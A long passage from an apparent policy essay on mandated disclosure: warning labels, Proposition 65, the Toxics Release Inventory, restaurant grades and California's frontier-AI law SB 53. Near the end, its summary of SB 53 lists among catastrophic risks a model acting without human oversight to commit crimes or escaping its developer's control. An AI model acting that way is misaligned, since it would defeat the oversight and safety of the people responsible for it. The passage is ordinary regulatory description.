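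If false alarms were eroding people's trust in warnings in general, labels should have become less effective as they multiplied. Purmehdi tested this with studies published between 1983 and 2014 and found no significant decline. This is reassuring, but the test was not very sensitive. The estimated trend was slightly downward, and volunteers in a label study probably pay more attention to each label than shoppers do. Warnings could therefore have become less effective in shops but not in experiments, partly because of the clutter that worried Williams.

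Addiction defeats warnings at a later stage, after people have noticed them, thought about them and tried to act on them. In Brewer's trial, the pictures persuaded an extra six smokers in a hundred to try to quit, but only about two more in a hundred were not smoking at the end. Janet Hankin and colleagues found a related pattern after the United States put warnings on alcoholic drinks in 1989. Among pregnant women at a Detroit clinic, light drinkers cut down slightly, while heavier drinkers, whose babies were at most risk, did not. An average can therefore make a label look better than it is if the people who heed it were mainly in little danger.

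This also weakens the idea that a warning gives smokers a free choice. Voorhoeve's point about temptation applies fully to a smoker who has been addicted since adolescence. The jury that held Rose Cipollone 80 per cent responsible treated her smoking as voluntary. Yeaman's memo would have been useful evidence on that point, but it became public only years after the trial.

Finally, a warning may contain nothing that its readers don't already know. That is the usual explanation for why smokers' beliefs didn't change in Noar's results, and it is also why the law doesn't require a label on a kitchen knife. But the trial shows that the law's reasoning is too simple, because the pictures gave most smokers no new information and more of them still tried to quit. A well-timed reminder can help even when people already know the danger. Whether that justifies a reminder depends on how often people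 forget, how much harm forgetting does them and how long they will keep looking at the warning.

### Intentions, choices and injuries

Very few of these studies count the harm that a warning is supposed to prevent. They record whether people noticed a label, what they remembered, what they said they would do, or which drink they picked on a screen. This is mostly because measuring rare harms would require impractically large trials. If an injury happens once in a million bottles, a trial would need about 1.5 billion buyers in each group to detect a 10 per cent reduction.

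Decades of research connect quitting smoking with living longer, so counting quitters in a trial is a fairly reliable way to judge a warning's effect on deaths. For most household products, the link between heeding a warning and avoiding injury is much looser. A volunteer who puts on gloves in a laboratory has heeded the warning, but nobody knows whether that volunteer would have been splashed at home. The correlation of .39 for safe-use labels is the most encouraging result in the literature, but it is based on the outcome least closely tied to injury.

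## Proposition 65, a law that put warnings on almost everything

In 1986 Californians voted for the Safe Drinking Water and Toxic Enforcement Act, better known as Proposition 65. In a poll that Robinson and colleagues cite, few voters knew that it dealt with warnings, and most thought it would keep toxic chemicals out of the water and the environment. Today people know it mainly for the warnings. A business must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly and intentionally exposes anyone to a chemical on an official list of those known to cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. The list has about 900 entries, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the law.

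The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), a state agency, keeps the list and adds some chemicals after expert committees review the evidence. It must add others automatically when the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classifies them as known carcinogens, or as probable or possible carcinogens with sufficient evidence in animals. Only businesses with at least ten employees have to warn, according to OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2015).

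Businesses don't have to warn people about a listed chemical if exposure to it is low enough. For a carcinogen, a business is exempt if 70 years of exposure at that level would cause cancer in fewer than one person in 100,000. The cancer risk from smoking is over 10,000 times higher than that. For a chemical that harms reproduction, a business is exempt if 1,000 times the exposure would have no observable effect.

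A lawsuit doesn't require that anyone was hurt, and the business has to prove that the exposure was below the threshold. Penalties can reach $2,500 per violation per day, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026). Public prosecutors can enforce the law, but private citizens and groups bring most of the suits. They must first send the business and the authorities a notice, and they can sue if no prosecutor has acted within 60 days. They keep a quarter of any penalty and can recover their lawyers' fees. In 2025 they sent over 5,000 notices, according to the National Law Review's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026).

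### Why a company that is unsure will warn

In October 2025 a company called Gamebreaker settled a suit over belts with vinyl parts that allegedly contained a listed plastic softener. The California Attorney General's *60 Day Notice 2024-03954* (2024) records a $3,500 penalty, $20,000 for the other side's lawyers, and a promise of "reformulation or warnings". Another company that sells vinyl belts, and does not know what is in them, might reason as follows:

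1. To find out, it would have to pay a laboratory to test the belts and an expert to estimate how much of the chemical a wearer absorbs. The next batch of vinyl might be different.
2. If it says nothing and receives a notice, it has to prove that the exposure is below the threshold, and it needs lawyers even if it is right.
3. If it loses, a single violation that lasts a year could cost $912,500 in penalties, plus the other side's fees. It will probably settle.
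4. If it prints a proper warning, it has done what the law requires. The law has no penalty for warning about a risk that isn't there.

Suppose the labels cost $1,000 and a settlement costs $33,000, roughly the average in 2019. Printing the warning then saves the company money if the chance of a suit is above about 3 per cent. The company can work this out without knowing whether the belt is dangerous, because the calculation, unlike the Hand formula, leaves out the probability and size of the harm.

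OEHHA has complained that businesses warn "prophylactically, as a litigation avoidance strategy", according to Mondaq's *Prop 65 Changes to Short-Form Warnings Will Cause Long-Term Impacts*. Part of the problem was a warning of two to five words that OEHHA had created for very small packages. OEHHA's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024) reports that its use spread well beyond such packages, and that many consumers wrote in to ask which chemical it referred to. New rules took effect in January 2025 and require the short warning to name at least one chemical, which makes it eight to fourteen words long. Businesses have until January 2028 to switch, according to Green's *Prop 65 Update* (2025).

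Requiring businesses to name a chemical should discourage some warnings given without testing. But a belt seller can still guess that vinyl contains a softener, and leaving off the warning is as risky as before.

### What the law costs beyond the sign

The most recent annual total in the California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlements by Year* is for 2019, when private enforcers reached 898 settlements worth $29.8 million. The Attorney General reports that 76 per cent of the money went on lawyers' fees and costs and 18 per cent on civil penalties. In 2017 there were 688 settlements worth $25.8 million, with the same share going on lawyers' fees and costs.

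A large share for lawyers can be reasonable, since somebody has to pay for enforcement and a small penalty may be enough to make a company change its product. But the lawyers get paid whether or not the settlement makes anyone safer. *Tentative Ruling* (Hobbs, 2024) describes a proposed judgment in a case over a travel carrier, with a $5,000 penalty and $86,250 in fees and costs. In 2024 the Attorney General objected to a settlement with the tuna company Bumble Bee because it let exposure to mercury increase without any warning, but the court approved it. A court also approved a 2012 settlement over propane tanks, despite the Attorney General's objection that the warnings would never reach the consumer.

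A bill that the California Assembly analysed in 2026 would require a settlement over a missing warning to either reduce exposure or provide the warning. Three committees had passed it with no votes against. The bill seemed necessary after four decades of the law, which is some evidence that private suits had become less connected to public health.

The settlement totals don't include what companies spend on their own lawyers, testing and new ingredients, or the time people spend reading the warnings. Suppose that every cancer is fatal and that preventing a death is worth $10 million, as in the cigarette calculation. Avoiding a lifetime of exposure exactly at the threshold is then worth $100 to a person, or about 0.4 cents a day. Two seconds of reading, at $20 an hour, costs about 1.1 cents. Somebody who reads the same sign every day loses more in time than she would gain by avoiding the chemical.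 If she reads it once and avoids the chemical for years, the sign is easily worth her time, but only if she can tell that it is worth acting on.

### Wolves and puppies

Robinson and colleagues think a consumer usually can't tell from a Proposition 65 warning whether a risk is large or small. They compare the law to an alarm that means "wolf or puppy about". Unlike the cries of the boy in the fable, the alarm is never false, since a puppy can bite too, but puppies are so much more common than wolves that people soon stop listening. A product that gives cancer to one user in ten would get much the same label as one that harms one in a million.

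An invented example shows how much information this loses. Suppose 1,000 products carry the warning. Ten of them cause cancer in one lifetime user in 1,000, and the other 990 in one in 100,000. The average risk is about two in 100,000, so a sensible reader who knows only the average will underestimate the risk of the ten worst products by a factor of fifty. If she could tell from the labels which ten they were, she could halve her total risk by giving them up. Giving up ten labelled products at random would reduce it by about 1 per cent.

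People who have not learned to ignore the warning may instead overestimate the risk. In a 1988 survey by Viscusi, adults in Illinois, where the law did not apply, imagined the warning on a product such as breakfast cereal. Sixty-nine per cent thought it implied the same risk as the original cigarette warning. On a numerical scale, 35 per cent placed the product's risk between that of one and five packs of cigarettes. The respondents were new to the wording, so the survey is better evidence about newcomers to California than about people who have seen the signs for thirty years.

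Consumers can't learn much from a missing warning either, because the state has made exceptions. Natural carcinogens in food, such as the aflatoxins that mould produces in peanuts, do not count towards the threshold for a warning. Wine needs only a Proposition 65 notice in the shop, not a label on the bottle. Warnings are also missing from home cooking. Acrylamide forms when potatoes are fried or baked, so a diner who avoids restaurant chips because of it will make more of it by baking potatoes at home, where there is no sign.

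Robinson and colleagues want the wording to give people at least a rough idea of the size of the risk. They are right that the present label does this badly, but they admit that their claim that it weakens other warnings is partly speculation, and Purmehdi's pooled studies found no significant loss of effect as labels multiplied. Sorting products by risk would also be expensive, because somebody would have to estimate the exposure from each one, work that companies now avoid by printing the warning.

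The state could more cheaply raise the threshold a hundredfold, so that only risks above one in 1,000 needed a label. Many warnings about small risks would disappear. But some companies now clean up their products because the label makes a small risk look like a large one, and those with products just over the present threshold would no longer have any reason to do so.

### Products that changed

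Liquid Paper correction fluid and some power cables were among the first products found to need the warning. Liquid Paper's maker reformulated it, and the cables got labels. Defenders of the law, including Polsky and Schwarzman in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, claim reformulation as its main achievement. When a company reformulates, disclosure has changed the company's behavior rather than its customers', as also happened with trans fat labels.

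Jennifer Ohayon and other researchers at the Silent Spring Institute, which studies chemicals and health, and the University of California, Berkeley recently tried to measure it by interviewing 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. According to the institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025), 78 per cent of them said that Proposition 65 had led businesses to reformulate products. Of the manufacturers, 81 per cent used the law's list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63 per cent said the law also changed products they sold outside California. The companies consistently said they would rather remove a chemical than post a warning about it.

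This account and that of the belt seller, who finds it cheaper to print the warning, are probably both true, but of different businesses, though they seem to contradict each other. A shampoo with a cancer warning sits beside shampoos without one, so the label may cost its maker far more in lost sales than in printing. A parking garage cannot remove the exhaust fumes, and its sign will turn away few drivers because the next garage has one too.

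The interviews are good evidence of how managers at big companies think. But the sample is small, at 32 people, and the interviews do not show how many products changed or whether the managers gave the law too much credit.

Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for the law's effect in blood and urine measurements of 37 chemicals. The measurements came from a federal health survey that examines about 5,000 Americans a year, and covered 1999 to 2016. California listed eleven of the chemicals during that period, so the researchers could compare levels before and after listing, both in California and elsewhere. If the law worked only in California, levels there should have fallen further than in other states.

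Levels of six of the eleven chemicals fell after listing, but they fell everywhere, and for none of the eleven was the average change in California significantly different from the change elsewhere. Companies may have reformulated for the whole country, as many of Ohayon's manufacturers said they do. Or the law could have had no effect and the chemicals were going out of use anyway. Of 15 chemicals that were not on the list during the study, 11 also declined. The study can't separate these explanations, because the law may also have changed products sold outside California, where the comparison group lived.

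After California listed some chemicals, levels of unlisted substitutes rose. The state listed bisphenol A (BPA), used in plastics and till receipts, in 2013. Between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 surveys, the median level of BPA fell by 15 per cent, while that of bisphenol S (BPS), an unlisted close relative, rose by 20 per cent. Something similar happened with DEHP, one of the phthalates, which make plastic soft. After the state listed DEHP for a second kind of harm in 2003, its level fell and that of an unlisted substitute, DiNP, rose. The state listed DiNP in 2013, and its level dropped by 65 per cent between the same two surveys.

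General worry about chemicals would not easily explain why companies dropped DiNP when they did, though campaigns and laws against phthalates were under way at the same time. Knox and colleagues think Proposition 65 very likely reduced exposure to DEHP, because enforcers had sued many companies over it and the settlements required new formulas. For most chemicals, they conclude that any effect of the law is too small to detect in this kind of survey, which covers only a small fraction of the listed chemicals.

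The substitutions also show that a reformulated product may not be safer. California has since listed BPS as well, and companies have been liable for penalties over it since the end of 2024. Nearly a fifth of the notices sent in 2025 concerned BPS, in products such as receipt paper and sticky labels.

Using the same $10 million figure, removing an exposure at the cancer threshold is worth about $1.43 per person per year. An average 2019 settlement of $33,000 therefore covers its cost if reformulation removes such an exposure from about 23,000 people for a year and the replacement is harmless. A settlement over a popular shampoo could reach that total within weeks, but one over a vinyl belt probably never will. A settlement that only adds another sign has a benefit only if people read it.

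### When a warning is compelled speech

The First Amendment limits what American governments can make a company say. The main test for commercial disclosures comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer. He had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require that disclosure. As Jenner & Block's *Ninth Circuit Decision Foreshadows Major Blow to Prop 65 Acrylamide Claims* sets out the test, a required disclosure must:

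- contain only purely factual and uncontroversial information,
- be justified and not unduly burdensome,
- be reasonably related to a substantial government interest.

A requirement outside this category usually has to pass intermediate scrutiny, which means the government must show that the requirement directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the Zauderer test strictly to California's rules for centres that try to dissuade pregnant women from having abortions. Licensed centres had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. By five votes to four, the Court held that the test did not cover this notice, because it was about the state's services rather than the centre's own, and because abortion is controversial. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had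 no medical licence. This was factual, but the notice ran to 29 words, in as many as 13 languages, and had to appear even in an advertisement with a two-word slogan. The Court found the burden too great because a long notice can drown out the speaker's own message, not because of the ink or reading time it takes. The majority added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long accepted.

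Businesses then used the test to challenge Proposition 65 warnings. Glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, was on the list because the international cancer agency had called it a probable carcinogen, while the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the glyphosate warning was not purely factual and uncontroversial, and that it also failed intermediate scrutiny. California had offered a longer version that reported both the cancer agency's finding and the disagreement, but the court rejected that too.

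In a similar case, a federal judge blocked new suits over acrylamide in food in March 2021 because the warning gave a misleading impression of scientific certainty, according to CalChamber Alert's *Court Grants CalChamber Request in Prop 65 Case* (2025), published by the business group that had sued. The phrase "known to the state to cause cancer" is legally accurate because the chemical is on the list, but an ordinary reader will take it to mean that scientists are sure.

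The Ninth Circuit upheld the order a year later. It also thought the requirement unduly burdensome, partly because many small businesses could not afford to fight a Proposition 65 suit, as Troutman Pepper (2022) reports. *Moran* had counted only the extra printing as the cost of a warning, but the Ninth Circuit also considered the cost of defending a lawsuit for not giving one.

In May 2025 the district court made the ban on acrylamide warnings permanent. California appealed in June, and LexBlog reported that mediation was due in February 2026. In August 2026 Arnold & Porter still counted the case among the industry's victories, along with cases over glyphosate, titanium dioxide in cosmetics, and diethanolamine (DEA), an ingredient in shampoos and lotions. The trade group that challenged the DEA warning argued that the chemical's listing rested on one study, in a strain of mice prone to cancer.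 In June 2026 the Attorney General agreed to a permanent injunction against the DEA warning without conceding that the warning was unconstitutional. The Attorney General can ask the court to lift the injunction if the science changes.

These rulings sort warnings by whether the science is settled, which is not how Robinson and colleagues want them sorted. A warning about a large risk may be lost because experts dispute it, while one about a tiny risk can stay if everybody accepts that the risk exists. The speech objection is therefore a problem for any law about poorly understood dangers, including laws on AI disclosure. The effect on Proposition 65 has been narrow so far. The DEA injunction covers only cosmetics and personal care products, and claims over lead and cadmium in food, where the evidence of harm is much stronger, were still widespread in 2025.

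## Pollution registers and restaurant grades, where disclosure works on the discloser

In 1986, the year Californians voted for Proposition 65, Congress required manufacturers across the United States to report their toxic pollution. Proposition 65 requires companies to warn shoppers, and some reformulate their products as a result. The federal law required no warnings, but its supporters hoped that companies would pollute less once everyone could see the figures.

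The law followed two accidents. On 4 December 1984 a cloud of methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people that night. The next year a similar plant in West Virginia had a serious leak. The Environmental Protection Agency's page *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?* traces the register to public alarm about these events. The register would not have warned anyone in Bhopal, because it adds up a year's pollution after the fact. Other sections of the 1986 law deal with accidents by making businesses tell state and local governments which chemicals they store and where.

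Under the Toxics Release Inventory, or TRI, a plant reports every July on each listed chemical that it makes or uses above a set amount. It states how much it released into air, water and land during the previous year, and how much it recycled, treated or burned for energy. EPA then publishes the figures. This part of the law does not limit how much a plant may release. More than 19,000 plants submitted over 74,000 reports for the first deadline in July 1988, according to EPA (2015). The list now has 799 chemicals and 33 chemical groups, and mines and power stations report as well as factories.

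The cost here goes beyond printing. If each of those first reports took 16 hours of staff time at $50 an hour (both figures are guesses), the total was about $59 million a year. If a life is valued at $10 million, as in the cigarette calculation, the register would have to prevent about six early deaths a year to cover that cost.

### Why reported pollution fell

Brookings' *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?* says that reported releases fell by 46 per cent between 1988 and 1999, while the economy grew quickly. By 1997 the EPA was calling the register one of the most effective environmental requirements ever. The law had not ordered anyone to cut pollution, so publicity seemed to have caused the fall.

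The best-known evidence for this comes from the stock market. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that when the agency first published the data in June 1989, journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most that day later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries.

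Disclosure can work even if investors do not care about clean air, because a high emissions figure might mean future fines, lawsuits or wasted raw materials, any of which makes a share worth less. Few people who live near a plant need to read the register, as long as a reporter does. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. In Campa's model, a company that expects such coverage cuts its emissions before a story appears.

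These studies are good evidence that the figures contained new information, but weaker evidence that publishing them caused the 46 per cent fall. The companies that lost the most market value may have had the most waste to cut, or regulators may already have been pursuing them. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui's study of oil refineries, treats the link between the register and the fall as a common belief that still needed testing, because most earlier research had studied share prices rather than what happened inside plants.

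The figures are also uncertain. Plants report their own releases, and the law lets them estimate where they have no measurements. The EPA does some checking but does not audit every plant. A company that finds a better way to estimate, or starts counting some of its waste as recycled, can report a lower release without releasing any less. A company that cuts its use of a chemical from just above the reporting threshold to just below it drops out of the register for that chemical, so its release appears to fall to zero. Nobody collected such figures before 1987, so there is no way to tell whether releases were already falling.

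In 1990 Congress greatly expanded the Clean Air Act's controls on toxic air pollutants, and equipment installed to meet those rules also lowers the figures in the register. The effects of regulation and disclosure are hard to separate because disclosure may have led to some of the regulation. The EPA uses the register to find plants that may be breaking other rules and to help write new ones.

More recent figures have the same problem. Air releases fell by 32 per cent between 2014 and 2023, and the EPA says electric utilities made the largest cut, mostly in two acids that come from burning coal. American utilities burned much less coal over those years because gas was cheap, and they would have done so without a register. Total releases rose from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023, though this was still 21 per cent below the level of a decade earlier, according to *EPA*,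 a news report on the figures (Borst, 2025).

The register probably reduced pollution, since the companies whose share prices fell most in response then cut their emissions most. Nobody knows how much of the 46 per cent fall it caused.

### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998.

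County inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but few diners ever saw the results. Now inspectors gave the restaurant a card showing its result after each inspection. A restaurant started with 100 points and lost five for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, and any restaurant below 70 got a card with its score. Each of the county's 88 self-governing cities could choose whether to make displaying the card compulsory, and until a city did, its restaurants could keep their cards out of sight.

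In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared inspection scores and tax records from before and after the change. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, compulsory display raised the revenue of an A restaurant by 5.7 per cent, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. B restaurants gained 0.7 per cent and C restaurants lost 1 per cent. Average scores rose by 4.4 points where display was compulsory and by 3.25 where it was voluntary.

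Higher scores do not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. After the grade cards were introduced, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely explanation was that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. They needed a measure that inspectors could not influence, so they used hospital admissions for digestive illnesses that nearly always come from food.

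In 1998 those admissions fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. As a second check, Jin and Leslie looked at admissions for digestive disorders that do not come from food, which rose by 2.9 per cent in Los Angeles. Using both comparisons in a statistical model, they estimated that the cards reduced food-related admissions by about a fifth.

This result became one of the most influential in the study of disclosure. Loewenstein and colleagues, who found little evidence that disclosure works, called it a paradigm of success. Nearly 30 places, from Seattle to South Korea, adopted restaurant grades after it was published.

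### The salmonella outbreak before the grades

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, also believed the result. He was helping to design a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle and planned to measure hospital admissions for food poisoning. But these admissions are rare and vary a great deal by chance, and the planning suggested that even a 20 per cent fall would be hard to detect in the trial. This raised the question of why a fall had shown up so clearly in Los Angeles.

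Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used the same hospital records as Jin and Leslie but covered 1983 to 2009 instead of 1995 to 1999. They also collected the state's counts of salmonella cases back to 1964. These showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state in the mid-1990s, just before the original study began, while northern California largely escaped it. Contaminated eggs from a single large ranch seem to have caused most of the outbreak. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures, and the outbreak faded.

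Orange County, next door to Los Angeles, had the same outbreak but no restaurant grades.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles, which was recovering from an outbreak, with the rest of California, much of which had had no outbreak. That comparison made the recovery look like an effect of the grade cards. Ho and colleagues ran the original model on the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, and found an effect of about the same size, even though none of those counties had changed its policy.

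The model also had a technical flaw, which the outbreak made worse. It let food-borne illness and other digestive disorders follow separate trends in Los Angeles, but it forced them to share one trend everywhere else. Using the southern counties as the comparison shows what goes wrong:

1. Admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 17 per cent in Los Angeles and by about 17 per cent in the other southern counties.
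2. Admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 8 or 9 per cent in both places. The cards therefore made no visible difference.
3. The original model blends the fall and the rise in the other counties into a single fall of about 5 per cent.
4. Against that blended figure, food-borne illness in Los Angeles seems to have fallen too far and other disorders seem to have risen too much. The model combines the two gaps and reports that the cards cut food-borne admissions by about a quarter.

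Correcting the flaw but still comparing Los Angeles with the whole state gives a fall of about 18 per cent in the original five years, so the choice of comparison matters more than the flaw.

In their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that Los Angeles had done no better than the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) found this implausible, because San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York, and the fall in illness had begun in 1994. The supposed effect also appeared across the whole region in the first three months of 1998. That timing is very hard to explain, because by Jin and Leslie's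 own figures the average Los Angeles restaurant had not yet received a card for about 85 per cent of that period.

The outbreak is a much better explanation, but the new analysis does not prove that the grades were useless. Its best estimate of their effect is zero, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 18 per cent to a rise of about 22, so a 10 per cent fall would fit the data. Ho and colleagues also did not re-examine the findings about takings and inspection scores. The cards probably did change where people ate and how hard restaurants tried to get an A, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill as a result.

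New York introduced letter grades in 2010. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that salmonella infections in the city then fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state. Los Angeles had failed to deliver such a result, but the New York evidence is weaker once the suburbs are separated out. In that analysis, infections fell by 8.8 per cent a year in the city and by 7.5 per cent in the surrounding counties, which the city's rule did not cover. Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters benefited from eating in the city. Such spillover is more plausible in New York than in Los Angeles, because Manhattan's population nearly doubles on a working day. But something else may have improved across the region, as the eggs did in California. The city also changed its fines, training and inspection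 schedule along with the grades.

Posting a letter grade in a restaurant window costs almost nothing, but the inspections behind it cost much more. New York set aside $3.2 million to introduce grading, which added about 19 per cent to its food safety budget. If the city spends that much every year, grading has to prevent about one death every three years to justify the expense, leaving aside what restaurants spend on cleaning. It may well do so in a city of eight million people, but the effect would be too small to detect in hospital records.

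### The case against mandated disclosure

The loss of the Los Angeles result is consistent with Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that mandated disclosure hardly ever works. They blame lawmakers, companies and readers. Lawmakers like disclosure because it lets them respond to a scandal without spending much or banning anything. Companies have little reason to explain themselves well. Readers face unfamiliar decisions, lack the background to use what they are told, and have other things to do.

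*TMI?*, Bubb's review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's 2014 book, highlights a passage in which they imagine a man who reads every disclosure he meets in a normal day. He pauses the television to read the small print in an advertisement, then reads the disclosures he meets at breakfast. Each disclosure might be worth reading if it were the only one, which is Williams's argument about the gas cylinder applied to all the disclosures in a person's life.

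*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) argues that better wording would not rescue mandated disclosure, which "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Part of the harm is that a disclosure law can take the place of a rule that would have helped. The 1965 cigarette law, which required a weak label and blocked a stronger one, is a good example. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) says that policymakers sometimes have to make the hard decision about which problems need real regulation.

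They are persuasive about contracts, privacy policies and most labels, and they were right to be suspicious of the Los Angeles restaurant grades. In 2011 they accepted that restaurant grades were an effective simplification, but by 2014 they doubted the "sensational" fall in illness, five years before anyone published the salmonella figures. Their argument is much weaker against the Toxics Release Inventory, because it is about people who cannot use what they read, and the register worked through investors and reporters who could.

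In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil accepted that many disclosure laws fail and asked what was different about the ones that succeed. They argued that information must reach people while they are making a decision, in a form that fits how they already decide. It must then change their choices, as when a diner sees a C on a restaurant's door and eats elsewhere. Finally, the company must notice and conclude that improving will pay.

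Restaurant grades were their model case, and as Ho and colleagues point out, they relied entirely on the Los Angeles evidence for it. Losing the health result weakens the theory, but the theory is mainly about how diners and restaurants react to each other, and the evidence on revenue and inspection scores still supports that part.

Few diners looked up San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores, so the city and the review site Yelp posted them on Yelp, where people were already choosing restaurants. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12 per cent relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one.

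Drinking water is a harder test, since customers cannot switch suppliers. A 1996 law made American water suppliers send customers a yearly report on contaminants and rule violations. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that the larger ones, which had to mail the report to every customer, cut their violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Probably very few customers studied the report, but it was enough for managers to expect that a few would complain at a public meeting.

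### When publicity changes the discloser

Four conditions seem to determine whether having to publish something changes a company's behaviour. They apply equally to chemical plants, restaurants and the AI companies in the incidents of 2026.

1. **Somebody who understands the information can hurt the company.** For the register this was mostly investors, reporters and regulators. Diners are no experts on hygiene, but the inspector had turned the expertise into a letter, and they could eat elsewhere.
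2. **Readers can compare one company with another.** The register uses the same form for every plant, chemical by chemical. A company that describes its safety record in its own words can always sound careful.
3. **Somebody checks.** Restaurants do not grade themselves. The register is weaker here, which is a large part of why people still argue about the 46 per cent.
4. **Looking bad costs more than improving.** An A was worth thousands of dollars a year to an average Los Angeles restaurant, which pays for a lot of scrubbing. If an improvement costs more than the embarrassment, the company will put up with the embarrassment.

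Restaurant grades can also become less reliable over time. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) examined over 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. The Transparency Policy Project summarises the results as grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. The grade cards may have caused some of this by putting pressure on inspectors. Before Los Angeles introduced cards in 1998, deducting one more point only changed a number in a file, but afterwards it could cost the owner money, and the inspector had to do it in person.

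Even when all four conditions hold, the company improves whatever the public can see, which may not be what hurts people. Leslie warned that American health insurers might chase good grades on criteria that did not serve their patients (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). The Toxics Release Inventory has a similar problem because its headline total is in pounds. If a factory replaces 10,000 pounds of one solvent with 1,000 pounds of another that is fifty times as poisonous, its reported releases fall by 90 per cent but the danger to its neighbours increases fivefold.

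## California's SB 53 and the price of telling the public about frontier AI risks

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, works more like the pollution register than a label. It requires the biggest AI companies to publish how they assess and limit the worst things their models could do, and to report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to show chatbot users a warning.

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, a much stricter bill called SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish information about their models and outsiders would have ways to check it. Newsom signed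 SB 53 three months later, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What companies publish and what only the state sees

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the version that Newsom signed. The law covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

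The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property, not counting falls in share prices. The model must also contribute in one of three ways. It might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user.

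| What the company produces | Which companies | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | All frontier developers | The public | By the time the model is released |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results, in the same report | Large ones | The public | By the time the model is released |
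| Frontier AI framework | Large ones | The public | Reviewed every year, with changes published within 30 days |
| Summaries of risks from the company's own internal use of its models | Large ones | The state | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The state | Within 15 days of discovery |

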